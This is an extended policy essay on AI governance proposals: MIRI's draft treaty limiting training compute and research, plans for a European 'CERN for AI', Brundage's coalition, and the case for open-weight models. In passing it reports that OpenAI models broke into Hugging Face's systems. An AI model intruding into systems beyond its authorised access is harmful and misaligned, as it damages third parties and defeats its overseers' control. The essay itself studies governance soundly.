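Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimate. Someone who puts it at 50% might share their fear of a coup and still choose a single project, if that project really would be more careful.

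### What has happened to the proposals

Some people support a well-designed merger now because they expect projects to merge anyway. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but Hadshar and Davidson point out that more than one could survive. If AGI costs $100 billion to train and earns $300 billion, two companies could each pay the full cost, take half the revenue and make a $50 billion profit. A government could also make the leading developer sell older model weights to its rivals, to keep it from getting too far ahead.

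Academics still discuss MAGIC, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites it among existing proposals. MacAskill's plan appeared in January 2026, but Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says its authors don't currently plan to take most of this work further.

The US government launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. Officials compare its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but it does not have the same structure. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that the Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in July. Universities lead 168 of them, and 157 companies are taking part. The projects apply AI to fields such as nuclear energy and new materials, and do not replace the companies' own frontier research. The White House accord of September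 also assumes several competing developers.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to go further than a partnership. He calls on the American left to support seizing the AI companies, which he considers deeply dangerous and increasingly embedded in the security state. Belfield thought nationalisation very unlikely, because buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars and taking them without payment would meet strong legal and political opposition. His partnership would instead let the companies keep making money from frontier AI, which he thought was the most likely way to get them to join willingly.

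## A treaty that forbids some AI research: the MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would leave no laboratory doing frontier research, whereas MAGIC and the allied partnership would each leave one. Countries that signed the treaty would ban large training runs and research into better ways to train general-purpose models. People could keep using existing models.

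The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues think nobody, including regulators and international bodies, yet knows how to give such a system human values, so they trust no institution to build it. They want a halt that could last decades. It might end once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and a closely monitored project existed to take over the work. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies the halt, though someone who thinks the risk is far smaller will find the restrictions too severe.

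### Two countries with a veto

The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, which could later add members. The council would act only by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules. If waiting posed a security risk, its director-general could immediately change a training limit or the boundary of restricted research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

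Other countries would have little say in the council's decisions, but they would have a strong reason to join because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might not be able to sign. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one for nuclear weapons, in which Taiwan accepts international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

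### Counting the operations in a training run

The draft agreement would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. A lower limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of models that predate the agreement, because many of these have open weights that can't be recalled. Runs within these limits would still need permission if they used more than 10²² operations. The developer would have to show the technical body its code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

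To find a run's total, multiply the number of chips by each chip's operations per second, the share of that speed the chips actually achieve, and the running time in seconds. An H100 can do 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. Suppose a company runs 2,000 of them for 30 days and gets 40% of their full speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other:

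2,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.05 × 10²⁴

The run is about twice the limit. The same assumptions give these totals for other runs:

| H100 chips | Days | Operations | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 | 7.7 × 10²¹ | No permission needed |
| 100 | 30 | 1.03 × 10²³ | Needs approval for a new model; banned as further training of an older one |
| 2,000 | 30 | 2.05 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
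| 50,000 | 60 | 1.03 × 10²⁶ | Banned, at about 100 times the limit |

Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin for error, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was still near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

### Finding the chips and watching them

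Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk on an earlier version of the agreement, put the cutoff at eight. Using faster 8-bit arithmetic and running at half their full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations and two years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴. Someone with a cluster small enough to keep outside a declared facility could therefore cross the lower threshold quite easily but would struggle to exceed the main limit.

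Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, but would lose considerable control over them. Their government would update its register of clusters at least every 90 days and give the technical body two weeks' notice before a chip moved. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Tracking them looks feasible, since Scher estimates that only about three factories make the main processors for AI chips.

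Existing chips are harder to trace. An H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, so a site with 100,000 of them needs power lines that satellites can see. To find small clusters, investigators would depend on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the threshold, but in an appendix to the draft, Scher and colleagues expect the search for the smallest to take two years. They also think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

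Once inspectors have found a cluster, they need to know whether it is training a model or only running one. In a large training run, groups of chips work on different data and constantly exchange corrections to the weights. Serving customers takes much less traffic between groups. If inspectors slow the connections, the owner can still run a finished model but can't train a large one efficiently. Inspectors can also ask the owner to declare what the chips did, then repeat a sample of the work elsewhere and compare the results. Scher describes research on these techniques as early-stage. Slowing the connections would no longer work if developers had better methods for training over slow connections. If inspectors had no reliable way to check a cluster, its owner would have to switch it off.

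Chips could eventually do some of this work. In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes chips that connect only to approved partners, or that stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their licence. He points out that phones already have similar security features. But these chips would have to resist a government that owns them and can take them apart, whereas a phone mainly has to resist a thief. Scher and colleagues expect chips this secure to take another two to five years to develop.

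### A fixed limit weakens every year

MIRI's limit, like MAGIC's, would become less effective as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues assume that training efficiency triples each year, based on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and co-authors. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and different co-authors, estimates a gain of about sixfold a year.

Training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so both would have been illegal to train under the draft's limit of 10²⁴. If efficiency improved sixfold in a year, a developer could then match either model within the limit, but a threefold improvement would still leave both above it.

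In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That figure includes training after the initial stage, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. A rule that starts at 10²⁶, like Belfield's for national regulation, would therefore miss most of these models. Anthropic has drawn the same conclusion and since June has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

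MIRI's limit is 100 times lower than 10²⁶. The table shows how long that safety margin would last at different rates of progress.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Until 10²⁴ operations do the work of 10²⁶ | Until 10²² operations do the work of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 1.5-fold | 11 years | 23 years |

At the fastest rate, a developer could match most of the 2026 Claude models within three years without exceeding the main limit. A little over two years after that, it could do so without needing permission. Today, a cluster of 16 H100s would need about 200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. After five years of sixfold annual gains, the same cluster could get an equivalent result in nine days.

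These figures are rough. A method that saves a lot of computation in a huge run may save less in a small one. Vladimir Nesov also pointed out, in reply to backslashN, that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest may have needed more than 10²⁶. But even if the fastest row is wrong by several years, a fixed limit wouldn't last for the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

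If the technical body kept lowering the limit, it would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both impractical and wrong. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, by itself cut the computation needed about sevenfold, and a new kind of AI might need very few chips. They therefore want to ban the research that produces these improvements. Even a ban that people sometimes broke could help a great deal, since slowing the yearly gain from sixfold to 1.5-fold would make 2.6 years of progress take 11.

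Another approach would limit results instead of computation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. They would cross each limit only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Such a limit would not weaken as methods improved, because a better method would lower the loss. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which gives models much of their skill at science and coding. A developer could therefore use reinforcement learning to make its model far more capable while staying within the limit.

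### What researchers could no longer study

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or getting around the limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Members could not fund, supervise, teach or publish banned research.

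The draft agreement would not restrict research on particular applications, including drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. But someone working on an application can discover a general method by accident. For example, a radiologist training a small network to read chest scans might find a technique that halves the computation needed to train any network. Publishing that technique might be illegal even though her project was legal. Her country would have to provide a secure way to report such a discovery and keep it from spreading.

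The clause would affect universities much more than the training limits would. A typical academic with four H100s would have to run them continuously for more than two months to reach 10²² operations, so the limits would rarely affect her. But ways to train a network with less computing or better results are a normal subject for a doctoral thesis. The licensing proposals would mostly not affect a student writing such a thesis, but this draft might forbid a professor to supervise it.

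Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and hope their restrictions would do little damage outside AI. As precedents, they cite American atomic secrecy and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to do some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Asilomar is a weak precedent for an imposed ban, because the scientists helped write their own rules, and officials relaxed them within a few years as the fears faded. Under the draft, a researcher could ask the division to change a boundary, but if the division refused, only governments could use the dispute procedure. In the United States, a ban on publishing would have to survive a First Amendment challenge.

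### Safety research gets no general exemption

The research clause contains no exception for safety work, but the technical body could authorise exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations and let a supervised training run exceed 10²⁴ operations. Either council member could veto this.

Much safety research would not need an exception. Researchers could still study existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations as of mid-2025. They could also retrain these models with up to 10²³ operations, about what 100 H100s do in a month.

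The treaty could block some safety research, because some safety methods also make AI more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, helps developers make a model follow instructions, but it also helped turn language models into popular chatbots. If someone invented a similar method under the treaty, the division might well ban it as an advance in capability, yet the halt is supposed to end only when alignment researchers have made real progress. Scher and colleagues could answer that researchers have years of work to do on existing models. That is probably true at first, but those models may eventually be too weak to show the problems more capable ones would have.

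### Watching the researchers

Each country would create or choose an agency to keep in touch with people working near the restricted topics and to punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on those topics or now worked close to them, and the researcher's own government could sit in to prevent misconduct. The officials could also track where these researchers worked and place auditors in organisations that looked risky.

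Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier development. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. But the plan also covers "adjacent areas", and about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. A French mathematician who studies optimisation might have to explain her work to officials from two foreign powers, and France would have no equivalent role in questioning their researchers.

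The authors concede that governments could misuse these powers and suggest keeping them narrow, open and under the control of several countries. They think the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give between one and ten people unmatched power. That comparison will persuade only people who expect superintelligence soon, because everyone else would be accepting a definite loss of privacy to avoid a danger they consider remote.

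The draft admits that even with this much surveillance, intelligence agencies might not notice a few people working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers. Scher himself calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. The draft responds that most researchers want to obey the law and have a paid job. The treaty would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, and inspectors checking a medium-sized training run might notice that it used an unfamiliar method. These measures would probably stop most ordinary academic work on the banned topics, but they are less likely to stop a determined government from hiding twenty good researchers on a military base.

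### Plans that would leave more research open

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, takes almost the opposite approach to publication. Released in July 2026, it describes a future in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to a third-party *Executive summary*, all new training would stop at first. It would resume after long negotiations, but frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms and give access to their models.

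Open publication would let outsiders see how developers train AI. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for lacking decision-making procedures but supports open publication, because people can't judge what is happening in AI without open, reproducible science. Publication would also spread every improvement to anyone with enough unmonitored chips. backslashN explains that Plan A treats publication as safe because governments would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit it. Anthropic's figures suggest that a smaller cluster than the planners assumed may be enough, so a covert project would become dangerous sooner.

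Home computers could become a problem for Plan A too. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes how Plan A's planners would respond if production of consumer hardware looked likely to roughly double. Governments might cap the number of chips and let companies trade permits for them, or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that nobody could use them to train AI. Either would be much less intrusive than inspecting people's homes.

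Aguirre wants governments to prohibit runaway progress to superintelligence, defined as precisely as possible, and to manage powerful general-purpose models through strong institutions. This would leave more room for ordinary research than the MIRI draft does, but someone would have to recognise when a managed project had become a prohibited one.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would restrict AI through American law instead of a treaty. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban based on traits wouldn't weaken as training became cheaper, but its scope would depend heavily on which traits were listed. Reason warned in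 its headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### If the United States or China cheats

A member that suspected a secret data centre could request a challenge inspection, and the country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. Each could also block formal findings against itself. Scher and colleagues rely instead on the two countries' intelligence agencies, which would monitor each other independently of the technical body.

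If one of them found convincing evidence of a violation, it could act without the council's permission. It would normally begin with sanctions and similar measures. After that, the treaty would allow it to sabotage or seize chips and, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as an act of aggression. The promise might hold if the target were a small country, but relying on it between two nuclear powers would be reckless.

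There might be little time to try anything milder. A country that expelled the inspectors and kept 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. A country leaving legally would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

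MIRI also considered having countries destroy their chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others far longer to respond. MIRI rejected this option because people would lose the AI services they already use, and because it thinks inspectors can monitor the chips well enough.

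## Public laboratories with wide access: the CERN for AI proposals

Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want governments to fund a new laboratory open to a wide range of researchers, whereas MIRI wants to halt frontier research. The name comes from the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but people use it for very different plans. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American nonprofit, uses it for a plan close to MAGIC, with a single facility for all frontier training and an agency to carry out inspections. Chatham House, a London think tank, discusses a laboratory that might only study the safety of models built elsewhere. The European Commission has applied the name to data centres and research grants.

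The plans below would create a public institution that builds or runs advanced AI, without forbidding companies to do the same.

### What CERN leaves out

Each member state sends two delegates to CERN's council, one representing its government and one representing its scientists. Each state has one vote, however much it pays, and most decisions need only a simple majority. CERN's founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Most of its physicists' papers are free to read, and the large experiments release much of their data a few years after collecting it. In 1993, CERN gave the software for the World Wide Web to the public.

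CERN can be this open partly because its founders left out the dangerous work. In an informal history that he calls a patchwork of inferences, Seifert writes that the United States backed a European laboratory without test reactors because it would slow the spread of nuclear weapons while still advancing physics. An AI laboratory can't separate dangerous work from useful work so easily, because a model that helps a biologist design a vaccine may also help someone make a virus.

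CERN also has no commercial rivals, so it can own the best machine in its field for decades. AI chips last about four years, and companies already own far more of them than any public laboratory. Chatham House adds that AI safety depends on values and social effects as well as technical research, and that some risks appear only when people use a system.

### A European laboratory for 35 billion euros

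The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, has a detailed plan for such a laboratory. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues set out the idea in *CERN for AI* (September 2024), seven weeks after Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, proposed pooling Europe's AI research on the model of CERN. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues then designed the institution in *Building CERN for AI* (2025).

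It would develop general-purpose AI that people can trust, and make Europe richer and less dependent on foreign technology. Petropoulos and colleagues want it to bring economic benefits from the first day and later be able to advance the world's most capable systems. At least a quarter of the spending on computing and staff would go to basic research, such as finding out how a model reaches its answers. The rest could go to training large models, applying them to problems such as running a power grid, and designing hardware.

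CFG puts the cost at €30 to €35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that €400 million buys and connects about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units. At that price, €25 billion would buy some 310,000 units, with roughly the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, a little less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The real number would be lower, since the money must also pay for buildings, but this was still a serious budget by the standards of the leading companies.

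The founders would be the countries of the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Each would have a representative on the main board, and votes would depend partly on how much a country had invested. The board would appoint the executive director and approve major decisions about building and releasing larger models, but would not manage daily work. Two groups of independent experts would advise it. The Mission Alignment Board would audit the laboratory's strategy and publish some of its findings, while the Scaling and Deployment Board would check whether staff followed the safety rules. Companies could advise the laboratory but would have no role in governing it.

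The experts can't overrule the main board, and nobody outside the board would formally oversee it. If the board released a model that did serious harm, voters would have to hold their own governments responsible, which is a slow and imprecise way to correct one bad decision among thousands.

### Open and closed work in one institution

Petropoulos and colleagues would let a programme director spend three months refining a plan with outside experts. If the laboratory's leaders approved the plan, they would assign it to a lower or upper security tier. Lower-tier programmes would mostly take place at universities and companies across the member countries. Upper-tier work, such as research on AI for cybersecurity, would almost always stay with in-house teams with very little outside help. Countries could also join as partial members, paying less and taking part only in less sensitive work.

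The laboratory would release its models in a similar way. At first it would publish the weights. Once models became too dangerous to publish, it would license the weights to vetted firms. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own servers and let customers use them remotely.

This order is sensible, but it makes the laboratory less open as it succeeds. Mythos-class models would probably belong in the last category already, so outsiders would get access to a European equivalent much as they do to Anthropic's models. Studying how well such a model breaks into computer networks would be upper-tier work, so members of a university group who wanted to do it might have to join an in-house team. Unlike Anthropic's customers, though, they could complain to a government with a seat on the board.

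### From the speech in Paris to EFAI

Von der Leyen said at a Paris summit in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a European network of AI laboratories, reply in *The European Commission is playing with words* that the Commission has not created one. Its "gigafactories" are a series of large data centres, and its AI for Science programme is mostly a bundle of grants. CERN, by contrast, has a treaty, purely public funding that lasts for decades, and a main site where people work together.

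A treaty takes time, though. By Seifert's account, CERN's took almost four and a half years from the first public proposal to ratification. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer a joint undertaking, a type of public-private body that EU law already provides for. EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, took this form and was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. But it then had great trouble hiring specialists and had only 36 staff in 2023.

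In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for seven gigafactories, as reported in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). In October it asked companies and foundations to give scientists models, computing power and data through a scheme called RAISE. According to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026), Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and others made the first pledges. This help does little to reduce scientists' dependence on the companies that provide it.

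The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the nearest thing to a laboratory so far. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission on 2 December. The Élysée's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), says it will combine public computing capacity with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes it as a nonprofit with €800 million in private commitments over five years. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it has more than €1 billion in initial funding and should start work in the second quarter of 2027. EFAI is closer than a data centre to what Hoos and Irgens want, but they want purely public funding and EFAI also relies on private money.

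### A mathematician's case against dependence

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. Mathematicians argued about how the company had obtained and released the result. On 17 September, the mathematician Terence Tao published a guest post on his blog by Dimitris Koukoulopoulos, a number theorist at the University of Montreal. The post, *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026), called for publicly funded frontier AI for academic research. Any researcher could use a basic service for free, through a chat window or an AI agent. Researchers who needed large amounts of computing, or many agents working together, would apply for it, much as astronomers apply for telescope time.

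He gives four reasons why science should not depend on a few companies:

- some research uses confidential data, and somebody has to answer for a breach
- researchers type unpublished ideas into these systems, and need to know that no model will later reuse them
- companies gain from quick, spectacular results, while science also needs checking, proper credit and people who understand the proof
- the companies' best models are internal, so only their employees and chosen collaborators can use them

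To illustrate the damage speed can do, he describes Julia Stadlmann, a young mathematician who worked for two years on the gaps between prime numbers. She improved a record that had stood for more than a decade, and AI-assisted work beat her result within days.

Koukoulopoulos mainly wants to change who controls knowledge and the tools for producing it. None of the four reasons concerns a model that escapes control or helps a terrorist. He accepts that public AI can't stop companies from pursuing scientific results, but wants scientists to have a strong alternative.

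His case is strongest on confidentiality, since a public service could promise never to train on researchers' drafts and let outsiders verify this. It is weaker on Stadlmann, because more people could overtake her if every number theorist had a frontier model, though she would at least have the same tools.

His plan still raises safety questions. Number theory underlies much of today's cryptography, so giving every academic free access to a public system as capable as the companies' unreleased models would raise the NSA's concerns at thousands of universities. The institution would probably need something like CFG's tiers, with a committee to decide which mathematicians may ask which questions.

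### Security first: Brundage's coalition

Another version is mainly meant to improve safety. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposes a civilian project that a few companies and countries would start and others would join. He is not sure the plan is right but thinks it deserves serious study.

The members would first design secure chips and data centres, because pooling their methods too early would mostly help thieves. They would then test each other's models and agree on how to scale up safely. Outside scientists could examine the inner workings of the best models on site or through a special interface. The members would wait until after these steps to combine their computing power and research secrets to build AI well beyond human ability.

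Access would widen at the end, when people around the world could use the strongest model remotely within limits, use weaker versions more freely, or run some models in secure local data centres. The project might also publish the weights of weaker models.

Brundage hopes to keep the technology in one project while sharing decisions about it widely. Governments and the public would help set rules for the AI's behaviour and decide what risks the project may take, and randomly chosen citizens might decide some questions. He admits that a badly designed project could concentrate power, and he has no settled answer on military use, which CERN's convention excludes.

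The plan doesn't require a ban on other developers, but the project must be far enough ahead of them to slow down when it has to. The plan therefore depends on the leading companies joining. Brundage thinks they might join to avoid nationalisation or harsh regulation. In 2026 neither threat has been strong enough to make them merge.

### How far public money goes

Several governments already give academics computing power without creating a new laboratory. Britain's Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, and OpenAI had the equivalent of about 300 times as many at the end of 2025. In 2024, when Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million AI chips, Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 in all of EuroHPC's machines, most of them old models.

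The table compares some public plans with one company's spending. In 2023 an American task force recommended the sum shown for the National AI Research Resource, whose pilot began the following year. Koukoulopoulos gives the Canadian figure, at most half of which is for public supercomputers. CAIRNE, then called Claire, and a robotics association requested the €100 billion, according to Science|Business.

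| Plan | Total | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private commitments to EFAI | €0.8 billion | 5 | €0.16 billion |
| Canada's AI computing strategy | C$2 billion | 5 | C$0.4 billion |
| US task force's recommendation | $2.6 billion | 6 | $0.43 billion |
| CFG's laboratory | €30–35 billion | 3 | €10–12 billion |
| Request by Claire and euRobotics | €100 billion | 6 | €17 billion |
| Anthropic's computing, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026 | | | Nearly $40 billion |

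The smaller schemes still help many people, because most research doesn't need a frontier training run. A typical academic who can use four chips at a time would gain a great deal from forty.

The gigafactories come closest to the budget CFG asked for. Koukoulopoulos reports that the EU offers up to €10 billion of public money for them and expects this to attract at least €20 billion more. Europe may therefore spend about as much as CFG wanted, but split it among up to seven sites with no shared research programme.

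### Would it always be behind?

If companies can keep growing, a public laboratory may spend years building models that the companies have already overtaken. The size of this lag depends on how much computing the laboratory can buy. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability sixfold each year, as Ho and co-authors' estimate implies. A laboratory with one-*k*th of a leading company's computing would then match that company's present model after roughly log *k* / log 6 years.

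CFG's laboratory would spend about a third as much per year as Anthropic now spends on computing, so it would trail Anthropic by a little over seven months. If EFAI has about €200 million a year, it would trail by nearly three years. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in seven months, so the objection about generations is a fair one against EFAI but much less so against CFG's plan. Both lags could be longer than these estimates, because companies keep their best methods secret and their budgets are still rising. But Anthropic's computing bill includes the cost of serving customers, which makes the estimates too high.

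Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports an EU envoy's deadline, which runs from the end of November. A quarter to a half of that time will have passed when EFAI opens. *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a more ambitious strategy that aims for 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. Its backers include the economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager.

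Petropoulos and colleagues reply that success doesn't depend only on money, and point to DeepSeek, which came close to the leaders with far fewer resources. This example supports the hope of following the leaders closely more than the hope of leading.

Being behind matters more for some purposes than others. A historian with confidential archives may be happy with last year's model, but a mathematician competing with OpenAI's internal systems would still be in the lower tier that Koukoulopoulos complains about. Safety researchers would have a similar problem, since the most worrying behaviour may appear first in models they don't have. Chatham House suggests that a public laboratory could arrange structured access to companies' models, but doubts that voluntary promises of access will mean much without regulation. It also warns that good researchers may not want to work somewhere that is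 behind.

### One more competitor

A public laboratory could also make the race worse, because a well-funded newcomer gives existing developers another reason to hurry. CFG's case for such a laboratory relies heavily on Europe's rivalry with the United States and China.

This objection is hard to combine with the previous one, because a laboratory three years behind would put little pressure on its competitors. It could still speed up the leading companies by publishing its research. If its researchers found a cheaper way to train a model, OpenAI could try the method the same week on many more chips. CFG's upper tier could keep such a result secret, but only if the laboratory's directors considered a general efficiency gain dangerous, even though much of their mission is to make Europe competitive.

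Brundage accepts that his project would probably speed up AI development at the stage when its members combine their resources. He thinks even a fairly reckless version might be safer than leaving the companies to compete unprepared. That seems plausible if most of the companies have joined, but otherwise the project, despite its unusually good security, would be one more competitor.

### Inspectors or researchers

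Spending billions on another laboratory may seem odd to someone who thinks the leading companies are the main danger. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, where a laboratory in Geneva would have had no power to intervene. Chatham House reports a related worry, that a new centre would draw safety researchers away from the companies where they can see what is happening. It suggests that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, might be a better model for some of the work.

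Funding a public laboratory need not rule out funding inspectors, since one percent of €35 billion would pay 1,000 of them about €117,000 a year each for three years. The Future of Life Institute proposes both, although its laboratory would also take over all frontier training. A public laboratory could develop tests and auditing tools for the inspectors, who might otherwise have to rely on the companies' own.

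Political attention is scarcer, and a government that has just opened a laboratory may feel that it has dealt with the problem. But the EU already has some of the legal power it needs. Its AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model sold in Europe in order to evaluate it. Petropoulos and colleagues say that the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these evaluations, has struggled to attract technical experts. A laboratory that paid competitive salaries and trained its own models could lend the office some of its experts.

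## The case for open models and open research

A public laboratory like CFG's would still keep its most dangerous models on its own servers and decide who may use them. Supporters of open models would rather have developers publish the weights. They think this makes AI safer, because outside researchers can look for faults and build defences without needing anyone's permission.

### From Llama 2 to Kimi K3

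In July 2023 Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, replied to the licensing proposal that Anderljung and colleagues had published a few days before. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, he argued that strict licensing and surveillance would probably fail or make things worse, partly by concentrating power. He wanted broad consultation and rules that could change as people learned more.

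Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* followed that October, the day before the first international AI safety summit. The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but said people can abuse closed ones too. They called the idea that only tight company control can prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

Early in 2024 the US Commerce Department asked for comments on whether to restrict open weights. Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, urged "great caution", and in July the department recommended watching for risks instead of limiting releases. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), written for the same debate, is less partisan than its authorship might suggest, since some of its 25 authors worked for Meta or Hugging Face, which publish or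 host open models. It found that existing research was not enough to determine how much danger open models added, and it proposed a method for finding out.

Those arguments concerned models like Llama 2, which were far weaker than the open models of 2026. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026), Uren applied the argument to the newer models. He thinks governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk, and should put their effort into securing computer systems. This is mainly a claim that restriction is hopeless. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that openness does good. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that his company used GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Delangue says that the systems that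 stop one attack can fend off millions more.

### Four premises and the replies to them

The case for openness combines four claims:

1. Many independent people find faults that a developer's own staff miss.
2. Restriction hurts defenders and small organisations more than it hurts attackers.
3. Knowledge spreads anyway.
4. Wide access keeps everyone from depending on a few companies.

Each claim in the case for openness gives some reason for it even if the others are false, whereas the case for restriction depends on all of its premises being true.

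Outside scrutiny requires more than chat access. Researchers who study a network's internal workings need its weights. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them, and that safety filters can block legitimate work, such as simulating how people insult each other online. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), even the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) praises open weights for allowing some kinds of safety research, including its own.

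But the comparison with open-source software is imperfect, because open models are harder to inspect and fix. A programmer can find a mistake by reading source code, but nobody can find one by reading billions of weights. The weights also don't reveal the training data, which researchers need to trace a bias to its source or check whether a model was trained on the test questions. And if an outsider finds a dangerous flaw, the developer can fix it only in the next version. Supporters can answer that the discovery still helps everyone who builds the next version, including closed developers. That answer is good for research on bias or honesty, but weaker when the discovery is a new way to get help with a weapon.

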